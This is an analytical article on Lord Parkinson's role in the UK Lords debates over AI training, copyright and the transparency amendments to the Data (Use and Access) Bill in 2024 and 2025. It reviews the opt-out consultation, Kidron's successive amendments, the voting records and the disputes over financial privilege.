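# Lord Parkinson on AI and copyright in the Data (Use and Access) Bill debates

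## Background to December 2024: Parkinson's role, copyright law and the opt-out proposal

Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay is a Conservative life peer who was a culture minister for most of the period from September 2021 to July 2024 and now speaks for his party on culture in the House of Lords. In 2025 he backed an attempt by Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer (one who sits with no party), to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI companies disclose which copyright works they train their models on. The government had introduced the Bill in the Lords in October 2024, and it became an Act in 2025. The underlying dispute over whether a company may copy other people's work to train an AI model without asking them began earlier, under a Conservative government in which Parkinson held office.

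### Parkinson's posts

Parkinson entered the Lords in October 2019. Before that he was a special adviser at the Home Office and Theresa May's political secretary in Downing Street, according to his official biography, UK Government's *Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay*. He became a junior minister in the culture department on 30 September 2021, left on 20 September 2022 and returned at the end of October. Between those two periods as a minister, he spent five days on the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*. The committee criticised the government soon after he rejoined it.

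On 7 February 2023 his department dropped "Digital" from its name to become the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and digital policy moved to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Parkinson stayed at DCMS until 5 July 2024, after the Conservatives lost the general election. The UK Government's *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State for Arts and Heritage* lists museums, libraries and the National Archives in his brief, along with "DCMS business in the Lords". Most of a department's ministers sit in the Commons, so its minister in the Lords answers there for all of the department's work, including subjects that a colleague runs.

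Opposition parties copy this arrangement. *Dr Luke Evans MP made Shadow Minister for Media, Creative Industries* (Evans, 2024) lists Parkinson's subjects in the shadow team of July 2024 as arts, heritage and libraries, with the creative industries going to Evans in the Commons. Since September 2024 Parkinson has had the wider title of Shadow Minister (Culture, Media and Sport), according to *Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay*, a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. His role in the Lords therefore covered music, publishing and film. Viscount Camrose, the Opposition's technology spokesman, led on the Bill because it was a DSIT bill. Camrose's speeches gave the official Conservative line on the Bill and don't show what Parkinson thought.

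### What copyright law allowed

A developer building an image generator needs pictures, possibly billions, each with some descriptive words attached. A program called a crawler goes from page to page on the web and downloads them. The developer stores the files and runs them through a training program, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until they capture the patterns that link words to images. Copyright does not stop anyone from learning from a picture, but it gives the owner control over copying, which includes downloading and storing. The UK government accepted in its consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that copying works to train a model requires a licence unless an exception applies.

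British law had one exception written for this kind of analysis. Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A university team could therefore rely on it, but a company training a product for sale could not. The researcher must acknowledge the source where practicable. Passing the copy to someone else, or using it for another purpose, infringes copyright unless the owner agrees. A contract term that would prevent copying allowed by the exception is unenforceable.

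Commercial developers had two other arguments. One relied on the exception for temporary copies, which exists so that a browser can cache a web page without infringing copyright. The EU introduced this exception in 2001, long before generative AI, and the UK Government thought it unclear whether training was covered. A company that trains its model in another country may also argue that British law does not apply, because copyright law applies where the copying happens. Rights holders rejected both arguments but had trouble testing them, because few developers said what was in their training data.

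The case that the government cited as the British test did not settle the point either. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training mid-trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, Tobitt (2025) reported. It lost most of its remaining claims in November 2025 and took the case to the Court of Appeal a year later. The law firm Pinsent Masons did not expect that hearing to resolve everything (*Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

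### The Conservative record, 2022 to 2024

Parkinson's own government had first tried to settle the matter in the developers' favour. On 28 June 2022 it announced a text and data mining exception, which would let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, for any purpose, without the owner's permission. Owners could still charge for access but, according to the notes to the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, could no longer "charge extra specifically for the ability to mine" their works. *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that owners could not opt out either. Ministers presented the plan as a use of Britain's freedom to write its own copyright law after Brexit.

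The government's plan for a broader text and data mining exception lasted about seven months. On 17 January 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged an immediate pause, according to Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining*. Two weeks later George Freeman, the science minister, told MPs that the government would not go ahead. He said the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the agency in charge of copyright policy, had argued in good faith that the EU, the US, Japan and Singapore all had wider exceptions than Britain, but that the proposals had not received the expected support. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, replied that no other country's exception was as wide as the proposed one, and that Singapore, the nearest match, was not a net exporter of music. Freeman also said that the plan had come out after he left government, during a period of turmoil,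 but the June 2022 press release quotes him, as minister, welcoming it.

Freeman thought the problem was real. Researchers had told the IPO that they often could not find the person whose permission they needed to use online material, and he wanted more talks before trying again. His written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2023) confirmed that by 2 May 2023 the government had formally given up the broad exception and would work on a code of practice.

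The code came out of a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, who had asked for a clear policy on intellectual property and generative AI. The government promised a code by the summer in its *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance’s Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023). An AI firm that signed up could expect a reasonable licence from rights holders, and legislation might follow if the two sides could not agree. The IPO's working group of technology companies, creative businesses and researchers first met on 5 June 2023, according to the government's *The government’s code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023). The deadline slipped from summer to autumn, then to the end of the year. The law firm Pinsent Masons understood that the whole group last met on 12 October 2023.

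On 6 February 2024 the government conceded in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that the group would not be able to agree an effective voluntary code. Ministers from DSIT and DCMS would instead lead "a period of engagement" and explore ways for rights holders to find out whether their work had been used to train a model. The government did not turn to the legislation it had held in reserve. Four days earlier the Lords committee had published a report on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a passage reproduced in Copyright Agency's *UK Parliamentary report on Gen AI urges copyright compliance and licensing* (2024), the committee expressed deep concern about the government's "commitment to fair play around copyright".

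Parkinson was a culture minister on all of those dates, though the science minister and the IPO were responsible for the policy. His own contribution came late, on 29 April 2024, when he answered a member's question to the culture department about what the government was doing to update copyright law so that professional creatives had better protection and fair pay. According to Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property* (2024), he said the government was "engaging with people across the relevant sectors" on an approach that would let AI and the creative industries "grow in partnership". He added that the two departments and the IPO were building on the progress of the working group, "which has now concluded".

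"Concluded" was a generous description, because the group had failed to produce the one thing it met to produce. The answer contained no date and no promise to legislate. It also left out transparency, although the February paper included a commitment to explore it. Written answers of this kind state a department's agreed line, so this one is weak evidence of Parkinson's personal view, but it does show what he was prepared to put his name to in office. Other ministers were saying much the same. When peers raised the subject in the chamber that May, a technology minister told them that no country had found a truly satisfactory solution, according to Parallel Parliament.

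### The consultation of 17 December 2024

The new Labour government took up the question after the election. Bryant, the minister for creative industries, announced a joint DSIT and DCMS consultation (Bryant, 2024). It aimed to give rights holders control and a chance of payment, give developers wide and lawful access to good data, and build trust through transparency. The consultation put four options to the public and ran for ten weeks, closing on 25 February 2025.

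| Option | What would change | The government's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0: do nothing | The law stays as it is | Owners go on struggling to enforce their rights; legal risk falls hardest on small developers |
| 1: always require a licence | Developers need an express licence, and firms serving the UK cannot escape this by training abroad | More control for owners, but the UK becomes less competitive and may miss out on some of the best models |
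| 2: broad exception | Anyone may mine works for any purpose, with few or no restrictions | Good for developers; owners lose control and payment, and the rule may conflict with treaties |
| 3: exception with an opt-out | Developers may train on works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the rights | Preferred, provided that transparency measures come with it |

Option 2 was close to what the Conservatives had proposed in 2022. Option 3 followed a 2019 EU directive and reversed the burden of the existing law by treating an owner's silence as permission. "Lawful access" included anything openly available on the internet. Owners who objected would have to reserve their rights in a machine-readable format, and developers would then need a licence. The UK Government promised not to introduce the exception without transparency measures, which might mean disclosing particular works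 and datasets, or naming crawlers and their purposes. It had not decided how detailed the disclosure should be. It was concerned about trade secrets and the cost to small firms, and pointed to the EU's AI Act, which requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content.

Under the opt-out proposal, a photographer who puts a picture on her own website and does not want AI companies to use it would have to reserve her rights. She can add a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which parts of a site to leave alone, but it works on the site and cannot attach a reservation to one picture. It is also poor at separating uses, so she may struggle to keep her work out of AI training while letting search engines show it to customers. She can also write a reservation into the picture's metadata, the descriptive information stored inside the image file, but developers do not consistently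 look for it.

A hotel then buys the picture for its blog, and a guest posts a screenshot on social media. The screenshot is a new file without her metadata, on a site whose robots.txt she does not control, so a crawler finds no reservation of rights there. To protect the picture, she would have to trace each copy and persuade each host to act, and she still would not know whether a developer had already collected it. If the law requires a licence for training, as rights holders say it does, she does not have to do any of this.

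The UK Government suggested that a reservation on one copy of a work might have to cover other copies too, with developers making efforts to avoid them all, and it asked the public what those efforts should be. Lord Freyberg, a crossbench peer with a background in the visual arts, raised a similar problem in a Lords debate on 30 January 2025, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025). He said that if a museum visitor photographs a work whose artist has opted out and shares the photo online, the opt-out becomes worthless within seconds. He added that volume is also a problem, since some photographers take thousands of pictures a day and each is a separate copyright work.

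Vallance, by then Lord Vallance and a Labour science minister, answered for the government. He argued that existing law already left a photographer with little practical means of using her right over every copy of her work, and that new and solo artists suffered most. A system that let her reserve her rights, backed by disclosure from AI developers, would give her a right she could use. He promised that the government would not proceed until the tools were simple and effective for rights holders of every size. The consultation paper added the economic argument that leading developers already trained their models abroad, beyond the reach of British copyright law, and that a clearer rule might bring that training back to the UK, where British law would apply.

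That last step is the weakest, because an opt-out under British law would not bind a developer in California any more than a licensing rule does. The benefit to owners therefore depended on companies choosing to move. Vallance conceded that quantitative evidence was limited, and one purpose of the consultation was to gather more.

Critics in the debate also denied that the law was unclear. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that commercial developers plainly had to license what they used, and that OpenAI had already signed deals with News Corp, Axel Springer and others. On this view, copyright owners lacked information and enforcement. Clement-Jones also objected that nobody had built a working opt-out. Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative and deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, noted that more than 40% of the top 100 English-language news sites blocked no AI crawlers.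 The government had used a similar figure to make the opposite point, that over half of news publishers blocked the main crawlers. Black's reading is more worrying for freelancers, because even companies with technical staff often weren't blocking crawlers.

Camrose, for the Opposition, was more cautious than either side. He said that AI developers too often used protected work without permission, but he feared "creating laws we cannot enforce", since nobody could easily tell whether a model had used a given work or in which country. He wanted international standards for digital watermarks, which might let owners opt out automatically. The critics had the stronger argument about how the opt-out would work, because the government's own paper listed most of the same faults. Ministers later retreated from the proposal, and by May 2026 they had no plans to change copyright law, according to Berry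 Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*.

### How the Lords could press the point

Peers can vote on a bill, unlike a consultation. A bill that starts in the Lords, as the Data (Use and Access) Bill did, has a general debate and then goes through committee and report stages, where any peer may propose an amendment and ask the House to vote on it. The bill then goes to the Commons, where a government with a majority can remove the amendment. It then passes back and forth until both Houses agree on one text, a stage known as ping-pong. Each time, the Lords can give way, insist on its wording or offer something different. If each House insists on its position and neither offers an alternative, which is called double insistence, the bill normally falls.

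The Commons can also reject a Lords amendment on grounds of financial privilege, its claim to the final say on measures that involve public spending or taxation. By convention, the Lords does not then send back the same amendment, though it may send another that avoids the cost. Financial privilege can apply to a duty on private companies if a public body would have to spend money enforcing it. Peers passed Kidron's first amendments on 28 January 2025, four weeks before the consultation closed.

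## January to May 2025: Parkinson's questions on ministers' meetings and delay

The Kidron amendments of 28 January kept the existing licensing rule and were meant to make it enforceable. Their full text, in UK Parliament's *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2025), gave the technology secretary six months from the passing of the Act to put draft regulations before Parliament that would cover anyone who ran a web crawler or a general-purpose AI model with links to the UK.

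Those operators would have to obey British copyright law even if they did the copying abroad. The rule applied to collecting data, training, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a trained model looks up documents before it answers. It would not have mattered where a model was trained, the point on which Getty's claim against Stability AI later failed.

Operators would also have to name each crawler, the company behind it, its purpose and the companies that received its data. They would need separate crawlers for search, training and retrieval, and an owner could not lose visibility in search results for blocking one of them. A photographer could then have kept her website out of AI training without hiding it from customers.

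The broadest duty would require operators to disclose the web addresses they had crawled, the text and data they had used for training, where it came from and how they got it, in enough detail to identify individual works. They would update this information every month.

The Information Commission, the data protection regulator, would enforce the disclosure rules. It could demand information, inspect a company, order it to change its practices and fine it up to the higher maximum in the Data Protection Act 2018. Copyright owners could also sue for damages or an injunction if a company failed to disclose, wherever the company was based.

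In her written evidence to MPs, *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, Kidron answered the technology industry's complaint that disclosure would expose trade secrets. She said that owners would learn only whether a developer had used their own work, and that a model's commercial value lay in how its makers curated and weighted the data. But her amendment called for a list of every address crawled and every text used, which would reveal a good deal about how a developer curates its data, and it left the question of who could see what to later regulations. Her stronger argument was that a developer with licences would already have records of the works it had licensed.

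Kidron also defended the choice of regulator, which had already studied web scraping in relation to personal data. Ministers objected that nobody had costed the extra work. She replied that the cost was small compared with the £126 billion industry it would protect. In May, the cost of enforcement was the formal ground for rejecting her proposals.

### The Conservatives in January

Peers passed Kidron's package by 145 votes to 126. According to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), 22 Conservatives voted for it and none against. Neither Parkinson nor Camrose voted. Camrose was evidently in the building, because he joined 115 other Conservatives in the next vote that day, on a different subject. UK Parliament's list for that vote does not include Parkinson, so he may have abstained on the package or been elsewhere.

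The majority was only 19, so the Conservatives could have defeated the package by voting with the government. Their abstention let it pass, but Alliance News' *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025) quotes Kidron's complaint that most of them were "sitting on their hands". Lord Black of Brentwood, who voted for the package, was "deeply disappointed" that his party had not formally supported it.

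Camrose explained that the government's consultation was "in mid-flight" and should be allowed to finish, and that the Opposition would return to the subject if the outcome proved unsatisfactory. But he and Lord Markham, another Conservative, had not waited for the consultation before tabling their own amendment, which would have delayed almost the whole Act until the government published a technical standard for digital watermarks on licensed content.

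Two days later Lord Foster of Bath, the Liberal Democrat who had secured a debate on the opt-out, still hoped the Opposition would change its position, but it changed little. According to Parallel Parliament, Camrose welcomed the consultation and said its outcome had to protect creative work, let AI labs innovate (preferably in Britain) and be enforceable. He was "all for" laws against unlicensed training if they could be enforced, but he doubted they could.

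Kidron's package addressed both obstacles he saw by compelling developers to disclose the works they used and making the country of training irrelevant. It could not guarantee that developers would disclose honestly. Camrose suspected that a lab training a very large model would not be careful about telling owners what it had taken, and a regulator can inspect only a limited number of companies. This is a reasonable worry about how well a transparency duty would work, but a weak reason for having none, since owners would know even less without disclosure.

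### The question about meetings

Parkinson's first known comment on the consultation, which had opened in December, came on 27 February 2025, two days after it closed. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, had asked the government for its initial assessment of the more than 11,500 responses.

Parkinson said there was "widespread concern" that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was "very happy" to see technology and AI companies but more reluctant to see people from the creative industries. Ministers publish details of their meetings every quarter, and Parkinson asked whether the government would consider publishing Kyle's sooner, since the policy was under discussion. He did not mention the opt-out or the Kidron amendments, although another peer had just asked what would replace the amendments if the government removed them.

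Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the technology minister who was answering, declined to publish the information early and said it would come out "in the normal way" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). She defended Kyle mainly by pointing to round tables that the ministers for AI and for the creative industries had held with both sectors. She added that Kyle had said that morning that he was open to meeting creative businesses.

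Parkinson then asked in a written question which meetings Kyle and his fellow DSIT ministers had held with each side since July 2024. In his reply of 13 March, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), Vallance again referred Parkinson to the quarterly publications for ministers' meetings, but gave a "current best estimate" of meetings involving officials, including those at the IPO.

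| Month | Creative industries | AI companies | Both sectors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| November 2024 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| December 2024 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| January 2025 | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| February 2025 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 41 | 34 | 17 |

The reply also covered July to September, but each of those months has only two figures and it is unclear which column is blank.

Over the five months officials met creative businesses more often than AI companies, which counts against any suggestion that the department as a whole had shut creative businesses out. The balance shifted as the consultation approached and opened. Officials held 20 meetings with the creative industries and nine with AI companies in October and November, then 21 and 25 from December to February. A difference of four meetings over three months, with another 13 that both sides attended, is too small to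 show favouritism towards AI companies. The totals also don't show who attended, how senior they were or what they discussed.

Parkinson's allegation was about Kyle, the secretary of state, and none of this shows whether it was true. An IPO official can meet a music licensing body without Kyle meeting anyone. The relevant evidence was in the ministerial returns, which the government declined to release early when Parkinson asked.

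Kyle later conceded something close to the complaint. On 22 May he told MPs he regretted that, by stating a preferred option, he had appeared to take a side "before everyone felt that they had been listened to" (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), a transcript of the debate). The remark suggests that the concern Parkinson reported was real and that Kyle knew about it. It doesn't prove Parkinson right about the meetings, because Kyle was talking about the impression he had given, not about whom he had met.

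### The Commons strikes out the amendments

By then the government had used its Commons majority to remove the whole January package. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes on Commons Amendments* (2025) lists the deleted clauses and what replaced them. Within 12 months of the Bill becoming law, the government would have to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The report had to include proposals on technical standards, access to data, transparency and licensing. Neither document would oblige a developer to disclose anything. Some MPs proposed the deleted clauses again on 7 May, as Westminster Brief's record shows, but the Bill went back to the Lords without them.

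Kidron returned on 12 May with a shorter version, Amendment 49B. It dropped the clause applying British copyright law to copying abroad, the requirement for separate crawlers and the owner's right to sue over a failure to disclose. Developers with a significant number of British users, or targeting the British market, would still have to publish information about their training data, identify their crawlers and give owners a way to find every work of theirs that a model had used. The government could set lighter rules for small companies.

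The amendment called this information "business data", a term from the first part of the Bill, which let ministers make rules about data that businesses hold. This let Kidron use the enforcement powers already in that part, including fines, without having to name a regulator.

Peers passed 49B by 272 votes to 125. According to UK Parliament, 156 Conservatives voted for it this time, including Parkinson and Camrose, and again none voted against. It was Parkinson's first vote for Kidron's proposals. A week later, the Conservative front bench said it had worked closely with Kidron on wording it could support. This was a big change from January, when the party wanted to wait for the consultation. By May the consultation had closed, but the government had not responded.

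### Parkinson's question of 15 May

MPs rejected 49B on 14 May by 294 votes to 168, according to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025). The formal ground was financial privilege, which angered many peers. Lord Black raised it the next morning, during a question about the value of British creative work for training AI. He asked whether the government now believed that criminals should go free if enforcing the law costs money. Kidron said ministers had used "procedure rather than policy".

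Parkinson spoke last. He reminded the minister, Baroness Twycross, that peers had backed 49B by a majority of nearly 150 (it was 147). He said the creative industries minister, Chris Bryant, was "hiding behind parliamentary procedure to drag his feet" while "this theft continues". He asked whether this was an acceptable way to treat the Lords and the creative businesses, and urged her to get her colleagues to engage properly before the Bill returned on the Monday. His language was much stronger than in February, when he had called the creative industries "thriving but threatened".

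Twycross replied that all peers needed to respect the primacy of the Commons on financial privilege, which drew a cry of "Oh!" from the chamber. She called this a principle, "not a procedure or a procedural tool". She said the government would not legislate until it had a practical plan that met all its objectives. Earlier in the exchange, which is on Parallel Parliament, she had pointed out that the previous government used financial privilege frequently. Parkinson had been a minister in that government.

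Parkinson's charge was only partly fair. The Chair of the Commons, not a minister, decides whether an amendment engages financial privilege, as the Deputy Speaker reminded MPs on 22 May. Amendment 49B would have needed a public body to investigate and fine companies, which costs money. Bryant had also argued the matter on its merits. A Labour peer later quoted him as telling MPs that "we all agree that we should introduce transparency measures".

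Twycross was right about the principle, but financial privilege does not force MPs to reject an amendment. When the next version reached the Commons, the Deputy Speaker said she would record the customary waiver if MPs accepted it. The government had asked MPs to reject 49B because it did not want a transparency duty in this Bill. Financial privilege gave it a formal reason that the Lords would, by convention, find hard to resist.

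The complaint about delay was stronger, because Twycross gave no date for legislation, even when Lord Brennan of Canton, from her own party, asked for reassurance that transparency would not have to wait years for another bill. But Parkinson was not in a strong position to criticise this, since his own written answer as a minister a year earlier had not included a timetable either.

He also told the House, without giving figures, that creative businesses contribute more to the economy than the automotive, aerospace, life sciences and oil and gas sectors combined. Kidron's estimate of £126 billion covers only the creative industries, and the comparison depends on the year and on how each sector is defined. The official definition of the creative industries includes IT and software services, for example, so the total covers more than the work of musicians, authors and film-makers. The sector's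 size is a good reason to take its complaints seriously, but Parkinson's ranking needs more support.

### The votes of 19 and 22 May

By convention the Lords could not send 49B back, so on 19 May Kidron offered Amendment 49D, which she had designed to avoid the cost. Its only firm requirement was that developers give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which of their works a model had used and how the developer had obtained them. The government could decide whether and how to enforce this, and could finish its own report first.

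| | January package | 49B (12 May) | 49D (19 May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Addresses crawled, data used, its source and individual works, updated monthly | Published information, with a way for owners to find all their works | Information that lets owners identify their works and how the developer got them |
| Crawlers | Name, company, purpose and recipients of data; separate crawlers for each use | Name, company and purpose | No specific rule |
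| Enforcement | Information Commission, fines and a right to sue | Compulsory, using powers already in the Bill | Optional |
| Deadline for draft regulations | 6 months after the Act | 12 months after the Act | 6 months after the government's report, so about 18 months after the Act |
| Lords vote | 145 to 126 | 272 to 125 | 289 to 118 |

Jones argued that transparency could not be separated from licensing, payment and technical standards. Transparency was one of four subjects in the government's promised report, and she objected to "jumping straight from reporting on four things to regulating one thing". She added that any duty would need effective enforcement, whether the amendment used "must" or "may". She offered to set up working groups of creative and AI companies as soon as the Bill passed.

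Baroness Harding, a Conservative, answered that nobody in government had denied the need for transparency, and that Parliament could begin with a necessary measure even if it was not sufficient. Another Conservative peer, a former culture minister, recalled that regulating online platforms had taken more than a decade because governments wanted to deal with everything at once.

The supporters of 49D had the better of this exchange. The argument against haste had some merit against 49B, whose deadline ran from the passing of the Act, but 49D gave ministers time for their report and then another six months. It removed the choice to do nothing afterwards. Kidron said this was the point, because a report with no deadline for action might only be a way of pushing the issue "into the long grass".

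The Opposition front bench agreed with much of this but would not press it. Its spokesman, apparently Camrose from the context, said that the government had "intransigently refused to act" and would regret it. But the spokesman also said that a responsible Opposition had to be careful about defying the elected House, and that "there comes a point" at which the government must get its Bill. Westminster Brief carries the debate.

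Parkinson voted for 49D anyway, as did 122 other Conservatives, including Markham, while Camrose and Lord True, the party's leader in the Lords, did not vote, according to UK Parliament. This was the clearest sign yet that Parkinson would go further than the official line. It does not prove a rebellion, because the voting list does not record the party's instructions, and Markham's vote suggests that front-benchers had some freedom. The majority rose to 171 even though fewer Conservatives took part than a week earlier. Crossbench support rose from 39 votes to 67, and the number of Labour rebels from seven to 18.

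On 22 May the Deputy Speaker ruled that 49D still engaged financial privilege. One MP protested that the amendment did not require the government to spend anything, since its wording was only that regulations "may" provide for enforcement. The Deputy Speaker replied that this was for the Chair to decide and gave no reasons. Kyle wrongly told MPs that the amendment contained no enforcement powers, when it expressly allowed regulations to include them. Kidron had made enforcement optional to meet the objection about cost, and Kyle now criticised the amendment's lack of detail.

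He also said he no longer believed an opt-out could bring the two sides together, but he would not put a transparency duty in this Bill. MPs rejected 49D by 195 votes to 124, according to Beyond the Vote's *Division No. 206* (2025), and the Bill went back to the Lords for a third round of ping-pong.

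## June 2025: Parkinson's two speeches on the Bill and the end of ping-pong

Parkinson made his first speech on the Data (Use and Access) Bill on 2 June 2025, in the third round of ping-pong. He had already voted for two of Kidron's amendments in May and had asked ministers about AI and copyright at question time. He told peers that the government's chief whip would at least be pleased that he had no earlier speeches on the Bill to repeat.

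Parkinson spoke among the back-benchers, although he was a shadow minister. According to UK Parliament's record, when he sat down, a government whip said that a cross-section of back-benchers had spoken and invited the front-benchers to follow. Camrose gave the Opposition's official reply later in the debate. He too asked the government to accept Kidron's new amendment but, unlike Parkinson, said the Conservative front bench could not "engage further in protracted ping-pong".

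### Amendment 49F

Kidron had by now cut her proposal down again. Amendment 49F, which UK Parliament prints in full, gave the technology secretary two tasks, both due within three months of the report on copyright and AI that the Bill already required. One was to make a statement to MPs on how much copyright infringement AI developers and their data suppliers were committing, in Britain or abroad, what harm it did, whether it put British AI companies at a disadvantage, and whether copyright owners had enough legal power to stop it.

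The other task was to publish a draft bill, which committees could examine before the government formally introduced the legislation. The draft would have to require developers with links to the UK to tell copyright owners which of their works the developers had used, how they had obtained them and who had supplied the data. It would also have to provide for enforcement.

Amendment 49F would not itself have required developers to disclose anything. Ministers could have published the draft and done nothing more, whereas 49D would have produced regulations with legal force. Kidron called 49F a "just in case" and said she would rather the government went back to 49D.

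### The speech of 2 June

Parkinson said the issue had "never been a question of party politics" because crossbenchers and backbenchers in both Houses had led the campaign. The voting lists for May (UK Parliament for the 12th, UK Parliament for the 19th) and June provide some evidence for his claim.

| Lords vote | Result | Conservatives for and against | Crossbenchers for and against | Labour for and against | Parkinson | Camrose |
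|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May (49B) | 272 to 125 | 156, 0 | 39, 3 | 7, 120 | For | For |
| 19 May (49D) | 289 to 118 | 123, 0 | 67, 1 | 18, 114 | For | No vote |
| 2 June (49F) | 242 to 116 | 95, 1 | 57, 4 | 7, 110 | No vote | No vote |
| 4 June (insisting on 49F) | 221 to 116 | 83, 0 | 51, 2 | 5, 114 | No vote | No vote |

The crossbenchers are the best evidence for his claim, because they answer to no party and those who voted backed Kidron by at least 13 to one every time. But almost all the votes against her came from Labour, and few Labour peers voted for her.

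The parties' positions also depended on which was in office. Kidron reminded peers that she had first proposed a copyright amendment to an earlier bill, when Labour was in opposition. In January 2024 Baroness Jones, who was now the minister opposing her, had hoped that bill would "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek". Parkinson came close to admitting the same about his own side in praising Kidron's patience with "answers even more frustrating than those I used to give her" when he was a minister.

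His own voting record also fits the claim poorly. He spoke in support of Kidron on 2 and 4 June but is missing from both voting lists. On 4 June a Labour peer who spoke after him remarked that he was nodding, so he was in the chamber until shortly before the vote. Parkinson gave no reason for not voting, but he was a front-bencher abstaining with his front bench and was probably following a party line. A week later Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, said his party's peers were "whipped on the issue of principle" that they should not challenge the Commons over and again. Camrose, Markham and Lord True, who had all voted for 49B, did not vote in June either.

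He next objected that ministers kept presenting "a binary choice between two competing sectors". He said responsible AI companies did not want to build a business on theft. Kidron had just described a five-hour meeting at which AI companies and creative people discussed how disclosure could work. Lord Freyberg added on 4 June that disclosure would help developers who pay for licences to compete with those who don't.

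This is true of some companies, but the biggest developers had asked for policies that rights holders opposed. Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher, quoted Google's view that "training on the open web must be free" and its warning against excessive transparency requirements. OpenAI wanted a broad copyright exemption. Developers would have to pay the licence fees that publishers receive, so their interests conflict even where there is goodwill. Parkinson also called the issue "existential" for the creative industries. Minutes earlier, Lord Vaizey, the Conservative he had cited on the two sectors' common interests, had said that the creative industries would not collapse without the amendment and that AI would not grind to a halt with it.

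### The Taylor Swift example

Parkinson's main example was Taylor Swift, who had just bought back the rights to her first six albums for a nine-figure sum. He said it would be "a cruel irony" if someone then stole her work and fed it into a large language model "with no transparency and no accountability".

The example conflates several rights. Swift bought recordings, and the copyright in a recording is separate from the copyrights in the tune and the words. A large language model trains mainly on text, so it is more likely to train on her lyrics than on her recordings. The recordings would be more useful to a company building a music generator such as Suno, an app that Lord Brennan of Canton described to peers two days later.

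Owning the recordings also determines only who can give permission to copy them. Whether a developer needs that permission depends on where the copying happens and whether an exception applies, as Jones reminded peers on 4 June. If a developer copied Swift's albums in California, American law would determine whether it had infringed her rights, regardless of the nine-figure purchase. Jones called the law "complex and disputed", which is hard to reconcile with Bryant's statement to MPs the day before that copyright law was clear.

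Parkinson made a stronger argument about transparency. Swift can afford lawyers, but even she can't easily sue a developer without evidence that it used her work. Most copyright owners are in a much weaker position. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a crossbench composer, spoke of writers and musicians who earn £2 or £50 from a copyright. Another peer's experience is a more useful example than Swift's. In the 2 June debate, which UK Parliament carries in full, he said AI companies had paid about £3,000 for one of his 20 books and he was keen to sell them the other 19. This shows that developers do buy licences, and roughly how much an author loses when they take a book without one.

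### Process and substance

Parkinson complained that the government had "relied on arguments of process". He said nothing in 49F engaged financial privilege, the ground on which MPs had rejected both May amendments, and asked to hear about the substance.

Parkinson was right about financial privilege. MPs rejected 49F on 3 June by 317 votes to 185, according to Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025), and their formal reason did not mention money. They said the statement was unnecessary because the Bill already required an impact assessment and a report, and that it was "not appropriate" to demand draft legislation within three months of them. The Chair confirmed a week later that the Lords' message did not engage financial privilege.

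Jones opened the debate of 2 June by repeating that the Bill did not change copyright law, then made new commitments. The government would publish its report and impact assessment within nine months of the Bill becoming law, instead of 12. If they were not ready after six months, the technology secretary would give Parliament a progress report. The main report would also cover models trained overseas and how to enforce any rules, two subjects from Kidron's January package. Kidron welcomed the commitments but said that they did "not add up to a real change" and that she was hearing of them for the first time.

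Jones objected mainly that 49F would prejudge the consultation. She asked what peers would tell the 11,500 people who had responded if Parliament had already put the outcome into law. Kidron replied that most of them were creative people who would be very happy if the government acted now. Bryant told MPs that the responses were more diverse than people presumed.

The objection has some force on detail, because the consultation had asked how specific disclosure should be, and 49F would have settled that by requiring enough information for owners to identify their own works. It is much weaker on the principle of transparency, which ministers had promised from the start to include in any package. 49F also left them free to decide about exceptions, opt-outs and payment.

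Bryant gave MPs a fuller case on 3 June, in a debate on Westminster Brief. He said the promised report would already do the first half of 49F. On the second half, he argued that one session of Parliament cannot bind another, and said he could not think of any bill that had required a future bill and dictated its contents. However, section 16 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 gave ministers six months to publish a draft bill on environmental principles and specified some of its contents, including a public body with enforcement powers. A duty to publish a draft also does not bind a later Parliament, since MPs can reject the bill or repeal the duty.

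His argument about enforcement was also weak. He warned that a transparency rule without enforcement would not make "the blindest bit of difference", but he had just criticised 49F for requiring the draft bill to provide for enforcement. He was more persuasive on timing. Committees examine a draft bill before the real one is introduced, so requiring a draft might have delayed the law. The obvious solution was for ministers to name a date for a real bill, but when an MP asked for a timetable, Bryant said only "as soon as possible".

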